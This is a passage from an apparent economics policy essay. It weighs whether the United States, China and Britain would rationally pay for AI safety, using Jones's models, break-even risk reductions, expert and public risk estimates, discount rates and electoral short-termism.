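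Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing the unknown values at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for instance, ranged from 0 to 2 per cent. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of national income and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. None of these figures includes any value for future generations.

In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero, because even the first dollar of safety spending brought less than a dollar's worth of extra life. Jones gives an approximate test, in which spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. In the baseline, the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk are worth 0.6 of a year's income, spending a year's income would remove half of that part, and the spending continues for ten years. The product of 0.6, 0.5 and 10 is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1 per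 cent instead of 1 per cent, the product is 0.3 and the person should spend nothing. The same holds if spending is only a fifth as effective.

These results show that a very high value of life is compatible with no safety spending. They also make it hard to put much trust in the 8.1 per cent average. Economists have much evidence about the value of a statistical life, but nobody has measured how much AI risk a trillion dollars would remove. Jones had to assume a range, and a more pessimistic one would have produced a lower average and more cases with no spending.

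Applying the model to one state is harder still, because the typical person in Jones's model faces no rivals. Part of the danger to Americans comes from systems built in China, and American spending can reduce that part only if Chinese developers adopt the results. If American spending could eliminate at most a tenth of the total risk, instead of half, the product in Jones's test would fall from 3 to 0.6, and the optimal amount for America to spend would be zero.

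Jones was partly inspired by the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He acknowledges that the comparison has many limits. People who stayed at home during the pandemic reduced their own risk at once, whatever their neighbours did, but a household that gave up 4 per cent of its income for AI safety would get almost no protection from its own contribution.

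### When self-interest favours taking the risk

The calculations so far assume that safety costs money but does not delay AI. Giving up AI for safety would also mean losing its benefits, which might include new medicines and much faster economic growth. The same citizens whose lives make L large would bear that loss. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk they should accept to gain AI's benefits.

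In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. How long society should use it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, measured by a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, satisfaction from consumption has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the annual danger doubles to 2 per cent, the AI is not worth using even when γ is 1.

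A second model has a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest one-off extinction risk that Jones finds worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality unchanged | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
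|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones finds the results more sensible when γ is 2 or more. In those results, wealth alone justifies little risk, even if AI makes everyone infinitely rich. Longer life justifies far more risk, because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life. If a person discounts the future at 1 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, the rest of her life is worth 50 years like the present one, if consumption is ignored. If AI halves her yearly chance of dying, it is worth about 67. She could accept a 25 per cent chance of losing all those years in exchange and be no worse off.

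This is a serious problem for the argument from extinction because it arises even if nobody is careless or indifferent to other people. Dario Amodei estimates a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. That is well above the risk that the citizens in Jones's model would accept for growth alone when γ is 2, but below the 29 per cent they would accept if AI also doubled their life expectancy. A government that believed Amodei and cared only about its living citizens could therefore still decide to go ahead.

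The case for accepting the risk is weaker if the state has other options. Jones's simplest model allows no growth once the AI stops. Tom Houlden corrected this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's paper, by letting the economy grow at 2 per cent a year without AI. In the case where this change mattered most, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15. Jones also notes that safety work may lower the danger, in which case a state might do better to wait until the risk stops falling. A state that waits gives up only the benefits of AI during the wait, so R is much smaller than if it gave up AI for ever.

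Discounting, by contrast, lowers the value of avoiding catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that if people discount the future, early gains from growth can outweigh later extinction, even if it is certain.

The prospect of longer life also affects both sides of the privileged-group condition. It raises R for a state that would have to give up AI, and it raises L because people who expect to live for 200 years have more to lose. In one such case in Jones's 2025 paper, increasing the value of a life after AI arrives from $10 million to $15 million raises the best share of income to spend on safety from 15.8 to 20.2 per cent. A state with high hopes for AI therefore has more reason to pay for safety research that does not delay it, and may have less reason to stop.

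### From small risks to extinction

All these figures are based on what people pay to avoid small, ordinary dangers, such as a fall from scaffolding or a car crash. Extinction differs in both the size of the risk and the kind of death.

Shulman and Thornley's programme reduces each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, or 1 in 18,000 a year. Researchers typically ask people about changes of around 1 in 10,000, so the calculation stays close to what they have measured. People could also pay the sums involved. The programme has a one-time cost of about $1,200 per American and is worth about $2,000 after discounting.

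Multiplying L by a large Δp overstates what a population can pay. At $10 million for a statistical life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the $85,000 of national income per American. Avoiding a 10 per cent risk would be worth $1 million, which most people don't have. Jones accounts for this by assuming that each further dollar of lost consumption reduces welfare more than the last. Without this effect, the best share of income to spend in his baseline would be about 21 per cent instead of 15.8 per cent.

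The standard $10 million value of a statistical life is too low, rather than too high, when people must accept a large risk instead of paying to avoid one. A worker who takes $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not take $1 million for a 1 in 10 chance, and most people would refuse any sum for certain death. An official who used the $10 million figure to decide whether the benefits of AI were worth a 10 per cent risk would therefore underprice that risk.

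The value of preventing a death also depends on how the person would die. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than on preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to deaths in a nuclear winter or from an engineered disease. Whether it applies to deaths caused by AI depends on how the catastrophe would unfold.

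Extinction would also leave no survivors. Jones's models treat the certain death of 10 per cent of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He accepts that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, and that their view would lead to more caution. The expected number of American deaths is about 33 million either way, but in the first case some 300 million people would remain to raise the children and keep the country going. People alive today care about this, and a state can count their concern without giving separate weight to future generations.

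A smaller effect could make the standard values too high. Part of the extra pay that a worker demands for a dangerous job may compensate for the risk of leaving his family without his income. In an extinction the family dies too, and the calculation already counts their lives separately. On balance, the standard values probably understate how much citizens would lose in an extinction, though nobody has measured by how much. If the true loss were twice as large, the $400 billion programme would be clearly worthwhile for China as well as the United States, but Britain would still recover only a quarter of the cost.

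## How low risk estimates shrink the stake

A government can accept that it would lose everything in a catastrophe and still think the catastrophe very unlikely. No safety measure can remove more risk than exists, so a government's own estimate of the danger caps the Δp it can expect from acting. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, and e is the share of that risk the measure removes, then

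Δp = e × p, where e is at most 1.

Officials who put p at 1 in 10,000 will expect at most 0.01 percentage points from even a perfect programme.

Toby Ord's estimate, which Shulman and Thornley use, shows how widely people can disagree about p. Ord put the chance of human-level AI by 2120 at 50 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe, if such AI arrives, at 20 per cent. Multiplying them gives 10 per cent over a century, or about 1 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Halving both of his numbers gives 0.25 per cent a decade.

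### Break-even reductions

On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to the United States. At that rate, their $400 billion programme would have to cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600, to justify its cost. A $10 billion programme of AI safety research would have to cut it by only about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000.

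Slowing AI development costs more. If the United States gave up 1 per cent of GDP for one year to do so, it would lose $280 billion, at about $85,000 of GDP per person, and would need to cut the risk by 0.043 points to break even. If the loss recurred every year for ten years, it would total about $2 trillion after discounting at 7 per cent, and the break-even reduction would be 0.3 points. Neither calculation includes any advantage that a rival might gain in the meantime.

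The table shows what share of the believed risk each measure would have to remove to be worth its cost.

| Believed risk of AI catastrophe this decade | $10 billion of research | 1% of GDP for one year | 1% of GDP a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 0.43% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 4.3% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 43% | Impossible |
| 0.01% | 15% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.001% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

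A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent has no reason to give up 1 per cent of GDP even for a year, because that would cost more than eliminating the whole danger is worth. The sceptic should still pay for research that would remove 15 per cent of the danger. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the research needs to remove only 1.5 per cent of it to be worth funding. A one-year slowdown would have to remove nearly half, which is a lot to expect of one country while others carry on.

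Jones's model justifies no safety spending at a risk of 0.1 per cent, so the sceptic's case for research depends on the first few billion dollars doing more good than Jones assumed. A small, well-chosen research programme might do that much good.

These thresholds are for a catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people. For one that kills everyone, they fall to five ninths of these figures. China's break-even threshold for $10 billion of research is about 1 in 43,000, using the Chinese value of a statistical life assumed earlier. For a loss of 1 per cent of GDP, China's threshold is about the same as America's, because the assumed value of a statistical life is scaled to income per head.

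### What researchers and forecasters believe

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its general question, it asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in the 2023 survey, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

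AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

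A government can't simply enter 10 per cent in the table, because the general question specifies no date. Spread evenly over a century, a 10 per cent risk is about 1 per cent a decade. The question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure that loss.

About 72 per cent of the respondents wanted more AI safety research, but when AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a slower one and 34 per cent a faster one. The break-even figures show how such views can be consistent, although the survey doesn't establish that respondents reasoned this way.

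The Forecasting Research Institute puts more precise questions to a standing panel of experts. In its survey of May and June 2026, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median expert forecasts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
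|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans instead of five ninths, every break-even risk reduction would be about 5.6 times larger. With the other assumptions unchanged, $10 billion of research would have to remove about a ninth of the 2030 risk to break even under slow progress, and less than a hundredth of it under rapid progress. Under slow progress, losing 1 per cent of GDP for one year would cost more than eliminating the whole risk is worth. Under rapid progress, the loss would be justified if it removed a quarter of the risk. The same expert could therefore oppose or support a slowdown, depending on how fast she expected AI to improve.

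Experts disagree about that speed too. *Introducing LEAP*, the 2025 post that presented the panel's first results, reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A commenter argued that the post had misreported the answers to this question.

The Institute had asked about extinction itself in a 2022 tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at near 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates come to about 0.4 and 0.05 per cent a decade. On the superforecasters' figure, $10 billion of research would be worthwhile if it removed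 about a fiftieth of the extinction risk, but a ten-year loss of 1 per cent of GDP would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk. On the specialists' figure, that loss would have to remove a little under half of the risk to be worthwhile.

Some alarming figures concern disasters much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of what the one-year slowdown would cost. A government that mistook these figures for chances of extinction would greatly overstate its stake.

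### Estimates from firms and governments

People who work at frontier firms often give higher estimates. Dario Amodei's upper figure of 25 per cent, reported by Axios in September 2025, was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date.

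On Hubinger's estimate, the ten-year loss of 1 per cent of GDP would be worthwhile for the United States if it removed about 2 per cent of the risk. But a high p only makes a large Δp possible. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 per cent chance of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. He evidently thinks such measures would help, but his estimate doesn't show how much the United States could reduce the risk by slowing down alone.

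Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have published an official estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a proposed ban on developing superintelligence because he wanted America to lead the AI race. His decision doesn't show whether he thinks the danger is small, or thinks it is large but expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway.

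The American public is more worried than that decision might suggest. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, 17 per cent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. But a standard cost-benefit analysis uses specialists' estimates of the probability of a disaster, so public alarm doesn't raise p.

### Low estimates and unreliable ones

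One argument for a low estimate is that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one, as some of the Institute's forecasters expected. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event led to strict controls, they would remove part of the danger without any spending today, so the Δp of acting now would include only the risk that later action could not remove.

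A government that waits for a warning is betting that one will come in time. The Institute's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Shulman and Thornley report that the best AI systems of June 2022 scored outside forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges on two of four benchmarks, even though the forecasts were less than a year old. But forecasters who underestimate capabilities do not necessarily underestimate the chance of extinction.

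Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have no comparable record or theory for extinction by AI, so they can rely only on personal judgement. A forecaster's success with ordinary events is little evidence of skill with extremely rare ones.

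Such skill is difficult to test. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, when the true chance is 0.1 per cent, and none of them happens. Even if her estimates had been right, there would have been a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disasters, so her record is only weak evidence that they were too high. Yet the difference between 1 and 0.1 per cent determines whether a ten-year slowdown could ever be worthwhile.

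The surveys also have problems. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that minor changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on researchers' answers in an earlier survey. In the latest one, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Only 10 per cent of those invited replied, and researchers at frontier firms were probably underrepresented. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey's framing, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* maintains that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

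Estimates can depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. At a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5 per cent, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. The attendees were self-selected, and the organisers had slightly changed the question. Employees of AI companies are also self-selected, though they may know things that outsiders don't. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

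Shulman and Thornley answer that the estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. A government that cares only about costs and benefits, and refuses to spend $10 billion on safety research, is implicitly judging that the research would cut the risk by less than 1 in 65,000. Uncertainty doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. An official who is 90 per cent sure that there is no danger, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is 1 per cent, should use the weighted average, 0.1 per cent.

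This reply is reasonable, but it could justify too much spending. Anyone can imagine a disaster with a 1 in 65,000 chance of happening, and a government can't spend $10 billion on each. It needs some reason to think that a particular programme works, and it needs to know that the programme won't do harm. If a research programme is equally likely to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 or raise it by the same amount, for instance by making AI more capable, its expected Δp is zero.

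Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Research that also makes ordinary AI products more reliable could meet that standard, but a costly slowdown would not. Their argument against relying on risk estimates is less useful for ruling out a slowdown, because it applies to an estimate of 0.01 per cent as much as to one of 10 per cent.

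## Discounting, elections and the neglect of small probabilities

A government can accept that the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent and still spend as though much less were at stake. The weight w in the privileged-group condition is the fraction of the loss L that the government counts. Government analysts lower w when they discount future benefits. A politician lowers it by caring only about what happens before the next election, and anyone can lower it by failing to act on a small probability that they nominally accept. Discounting is official policy with published rates, and economists can defend it. Electoral short-sightedness and the neglect of small probabilities are harder to defend and measure.

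### How discounting works

Shulman and Thornley mention two reasons to discount. Money spent on safety today could earn a return elsewhere, and people prefer to have good things sooner. If a benefit B arrives in t years and the annual discount rate is r, its value today is

B / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>.

When nothing else reduces the stake, w is therefore 1 / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>.

Shulman and Thornley's programme is worth $1.27 trillion to the United States before discounting. The table shows its value at three discount rates that US agencies have used.

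| Benefit arrives in | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.20 trillion | $1.16 trillion | $1.04 trillion |
| 10 years | $1.04 trillion | $945 billion | $646 billion |
| 30 years | $701 billion | $523 billion | $167 billion |
| 50 years | $472 billion | $290 billion | $43 billion |

The discount rate matters less the sooner people expect the danger. At 7 per cent, a benefit three years away is worth about $1.04 trillion, the same as a benefit ten years away at 2 per cent. The programme justifies its $400 billion cost at 7 per cent only if the benefit arrives within about 17 years, compared with about 58 years at 2 per cent. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years therefore can't use discounting to justify doing little. But a near danger leaves less time for research to have any effect, so Δp may fall as w rises.

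If the benefit arrived in ten equal yearly parts instead of all at the end of the decade, it would be worth $892 billion at a 7 per cent discount rate.

Individuals often discount the future much more steeply than governments do. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted it by about 33 per cent a year on average, although the estimates are very uncertain. Models of whole economies typically use about 5 per cent. At 33 per cent, the $1.27 trillion shrinks to $73 billion, far less than the programme costs. If the AI measures produce a fifth of the benefit, as assumed earlier, they would be worth about $15 billion, still more than the $10 billion they cost.

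### The American rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and regulation, tells agencies which discount rates to use. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulations, agencies should run calculations at both 3 and 7 per cent. In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB replaced both rates with a default of 2 per cent, falling gradually for effects more than half a century away. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, note that an earlier draft had proposed 1.7 per cent. The revision also let agencies count some effects on foreigners living abroad, which could have justified stricter safety rules than harm to Americans alone would.

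The revision lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 circular. OMB did so in February.

Safety research is a spending programme, so it falls under a separate circular, A-94, which OMB also revised in November 2023. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), revoked that revision in April 2025 and restored the 1992 version, which uses a 7 per cent discount rate as its base case.

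Returning the discount rate from 2 to 7 per cent cuts the value of Shulman and Thornley's programme by nearly two fifths, but the programme still passes a cost-benefit test. The rate would matter more for China, where the programme barely passes at 7 per cent but would be worth about $700 billion at 2 per cent.

The executive order can also obstruct a safety rule for reasons unrelated to time. An agency that proposes a new regulation must name at least ten existing ones for repeal and, as far as the law permits, offset the new costs by eliminating existing costs. Because these limits ignore benefits, they could hinder a rule requiring AI firms to test their models even if its benefits were many times its costs. But the order exempts regulations on military and national security functions and lets OMB's director exempt others, so an administration that wanted such a rule could probably issue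 it.

### When danger itself makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner argue that the risk of extinction is itself a reason to discount the future. In their model, each person has a chance m of dying in any year, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. A selfish person weights next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M), because either event would stop him from enjoying it. A person who cares as much about her descendants as about herself weights it by 1 − M if the population is constant, since newborns replace those who die. No one is born after extinction, so a higher M makes even the altruist less patient.

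If m and M are both 1 per cent, the selfish person discounts at about 2 per cent a year and the altruist at 1 per cent. If both come to believe that M is 5 per cent, their rates rise to about 6 and 5 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will succeed, since people can then approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time.

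How much this weakens the case for AI safety depends on whether the danger lasts. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent a year for ever, humanity can expect to survive about 10 more years, and lowering the risk to 9 per cent adds only about one. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, lowering it to 1 per cent raises expected survival from 50 years to 100. A society in constant great danger therefore gains less from removing one percentage point, because something else will probably destroy it soon. But the danger from AI may pass once developers learn to control their systems. Removing one point of risk would then be worth the same whether the risk was 10 per cent or 2, because a society that survives gets the whole of its remaining future.

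The effect is also small at the annual risk that Shulman and Thornley assume, which is less than 0.2 per cent. Allowing for the chance that a catastrophe happens before the benefit arrives would lower the $646 billion by about $12 billion. The paradox becomes serious only for people who think the annual risk is several per cent and will stay there.

### Leaders who count only their own term

A discount rate applies to everyone's future benefits, but a politician may ignore any benefit that arrives after the next election. Suppose a president is two years from an election and counts only the deaths that a programme would prevent in that time. If the risk is the same in each of the next ten years, she counts two tenths of the benefit, so w is 0.2. Even before discounting, the American benefit she counts falls from $1.27 trillion to $254 billion, so she rejects the $400 billion programme. With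 four years left, she would count $508 billion and accept it.

The AI measures do better. Their fifth of the benefit is worth about $51 billion to the president with a two-year horizon, five times their cost, but only if they work immediately. If research takes three years to change how developers build their systems, she counts none of its benefit.

The president rejected the whole programme because the government paid for all of it at the start. If the government instead paid $40 billion a year, and each year's spending reduced that year's risk, she would compare $80 billion of costs with $254 billion of benefits and approve it. A short horizon mainly discourages spending that comes well before its benefit, as most research spending does.

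The reply from extinction is that leaving office would not save a president from an AI catastrophe, though she may have left before a bridge she neglected falls. But her own survival gives her little reason to act. At the current official value of a statistical life, the programme's reduction in her own risk of death is worth less than $8,000, and many politicians would give up far more than that to stay in power. The programme's value reaches billions of dollars only if she counts other people's lives.

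*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models each state as a single rational actor and acknowledges that this is a limitation. In practice, the party that governs the United States also tries to win a presidential election every four years, so it may favour short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the votes those counties cast in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of future damage. If an additional dollar would have prevented that much, a government that declined to spend it was valuing the prevented damage at less than about a fifteenth of its dollar amount.

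Disaster relief has a political advantage over prevention because recipients know they received it and who sent it, while nobody can identify a house that would have flooded without a new drain. An AI disaster that killed a few hundred people would give a president the same opportunity to win votes by responding. Extinction would leave no survivors to help or to vote, so the only useful spending would be on prevention, which voters failed to reward.

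Voters may be less short-sighted than their behaviour suggests. Between 1985 and 2010, federal authorities devoted only 3 per cent of disaster spending to preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on a study that attributed opposition to a lack of information about the advantages of preparedness over relief, not to a lack of experience with disasters. If information is the main obstacle, a president could win support for AI safety by explaining what the money buys, without waiting for a disaster. That would be harder than explaining flood defences, since nobody can yet show that $1 of AI safety research prevents $15 of damage.

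### Whether Chinese leaders look further ahead

China's top leaders do not face competitive elections. The country abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012. A leader in his position could count all ten years of the programme's benefit, which would make w five times as large as it is for the American president with a two-year horizon.

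In a 1993 article on dictatorship and development, Olson argued that a ruler who expects to keep taxing a country has an interest in its prosperity, but an autocrat who fears losing power soon will take what he can at once. The security of a leader's position therefore matters more than the absence of elections, and outsiders can't easily tell how secure a Chinese leader feels. Xi also has a political calendar, since the party holds a congress every five years and the next is due in 2027.

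Chinese policy looks further ahead than most. The government publishes five-year plans, and its 2017 national AI plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation. But a leader who thinks in decades gives more weight to the later rewards of winning the AI race as well as to the later dangers, so a longer horizon can increase both R and the left side of the privileged-group condition.

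Long tenure at the top also does little to lengthen the horizons of the officials below. In a 2005 study of provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted. Such a system rewards an official for this year's output and gives him little reason to delay a profitable AI project because of a danger that may never appear. Victor Shih and colleagues challenged that account in 2012, finding no sign that strong growth helped members of the party's Central Committee to rise and giving more weight to factional ties. An official who depends on a patron may have a short horizon too, but it would depend on the patron's fortunes rather than on growth.

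Singer and Sheehan describe Chinese AI policy as swinging between control and growth, which is also evidence against a steady long-term view. If long tenure led leaders to give risk a constant weight, policy should change with the danger, not with Beijing's confidence in its economy. On the earlier figures, China would need to count about 93 per cent of the discounted benefit to justify the whole $400 billion programme, but only 12 per cent to justify the AI measures. The uncertainty about Chinese horizons is therefore large enough to determine whether the whole programme is justified, but probably not whether the AI measures are.

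### Overreaction and neglect

An official neglects a small probability of catastrophe when he accepts an estimate of 1 per cent but acts as though it were zero. If he thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 and spends little on prevention, he is acting on a low estimate rather than neglecting it. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used a similar term for nearly the opposite mistake. He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. They may then demand costly protection against very unlikely harms.

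One experiment that Sunstein drew on shows the pattern. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid either a painful electric shock or the loss of $20. The table gives the typical answers.

| Chance of the outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid an electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When money was at stake, the payment rose 18-fold as the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, but for the shock it less than doubled. A public that thought about AI this way would press its government to spend more than the country's full stake could justify, and would support almost as much spending against a risk of 0.1 per cent as against one of 10 per cent.

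People can also ignore a small risk. In an experiment published in 1993, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had participants bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Many bid nothing, while others bid far more than their expected loss, so an average of the bids would describe almost nobody. A country's citizens could be similarly divided over AI, with some demanding drastic action and others none, and its policy would then depend on which group had more influence.

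Jonathan Wiener, a specialist in risk regulation, explained in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) why extreme risks are especially likely to be ignored. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody remembers a catastrophe that has never happened. They also feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. The threat of punishment deters little if the disaster would destroy the courts and governments that could impose it. Fishermen who deplete a shared fishery can see their catches fall and agree on limits, but a society can't learn from its own extinction. Wiener considered this a better argument for precaution than uncertainty alone.

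Growiec and Prettner also argue that people in policy debates easily dismiss a risk as speculative because it has never materialised. That reasoning gives the same answer however large the true risk is. Growiec and Prettner think governments now behave as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. But inaction alone doesn't show that governments are neglecting the risk, since they might also do nothing because they estimate it to be low, plan over a short horizon or believe that nothing would help.

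### What worried voters vote on

American voters do not seem to treat the risk from AI as zero. In the Politico poll described earlier, 37 per cent saw at least a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites 2025 polling by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop it until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. The paper treats a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 as support for this result, but that poll addressed a different question and found that 61 per cent thought AI threatened humanity.

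These answers suggest that many people are more worried than the typical expert. They do not show probability neglect in Sunstein's sense, since someone who believes that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity is responding to a high estimate of the risk. To detect probability neglect, a pollster could tell some respondents that the risk is 0.1 per cent and others that it is 10 per cent, and ask both groups how much they would give up to remove it. If their answers barely differed, Sunstein's description would fit.

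A president who wants to win an election needs to know how many people will change their vote over AI. The midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in its exit poll, and that most voters thought AI did more harm than good. Large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community. But the economy was the top issue in the CBS News (2026) national exit poll, followed by the state of democracy.

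Opposition to data centres seems to have helped Democrats. Most opponents voted for them, and candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made the issue central to successful campaigns. An exit poll can't show how many of those opponents would have voted Democratic anyway. Most Republicans also opposed having a new data centre nearby, but most of them still voted Republican, so the issue did not outweigh their party loyalty.

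Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of how much voters care about extinction. Earlier CBS polling linked this opposition to worries about the local environment and resources. A family that dislikes the noise or fears for its water supply would be just as satisfied if the company built elsewhere, which would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) finds that local measures on data centres were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. Most of the restrictions passed, including 21 in Ohio, though some only changed zoning or required official approval. Cato, which opposes a national ban, also points to Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia.

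Even a large majority can have little effect if few of its members feel strongly. Suppose that 64 per cent of voters want to delay superintelligence but only 1 in 100 of them would switch parties over it, while 3 in 100 of the remaining voters would switch to protect a growing industry. A candidate who supports the delay gains 0.64 per cent of the electorate and loses 1.08 per cent. The polls of 2025 and 2026 measure the size of the worried majority much better than those switching rates. On present evidence, a president would have a clear electoral reason to keep data centres away from unwilling towns and a much weaker one to pay for protection against catastrophe.

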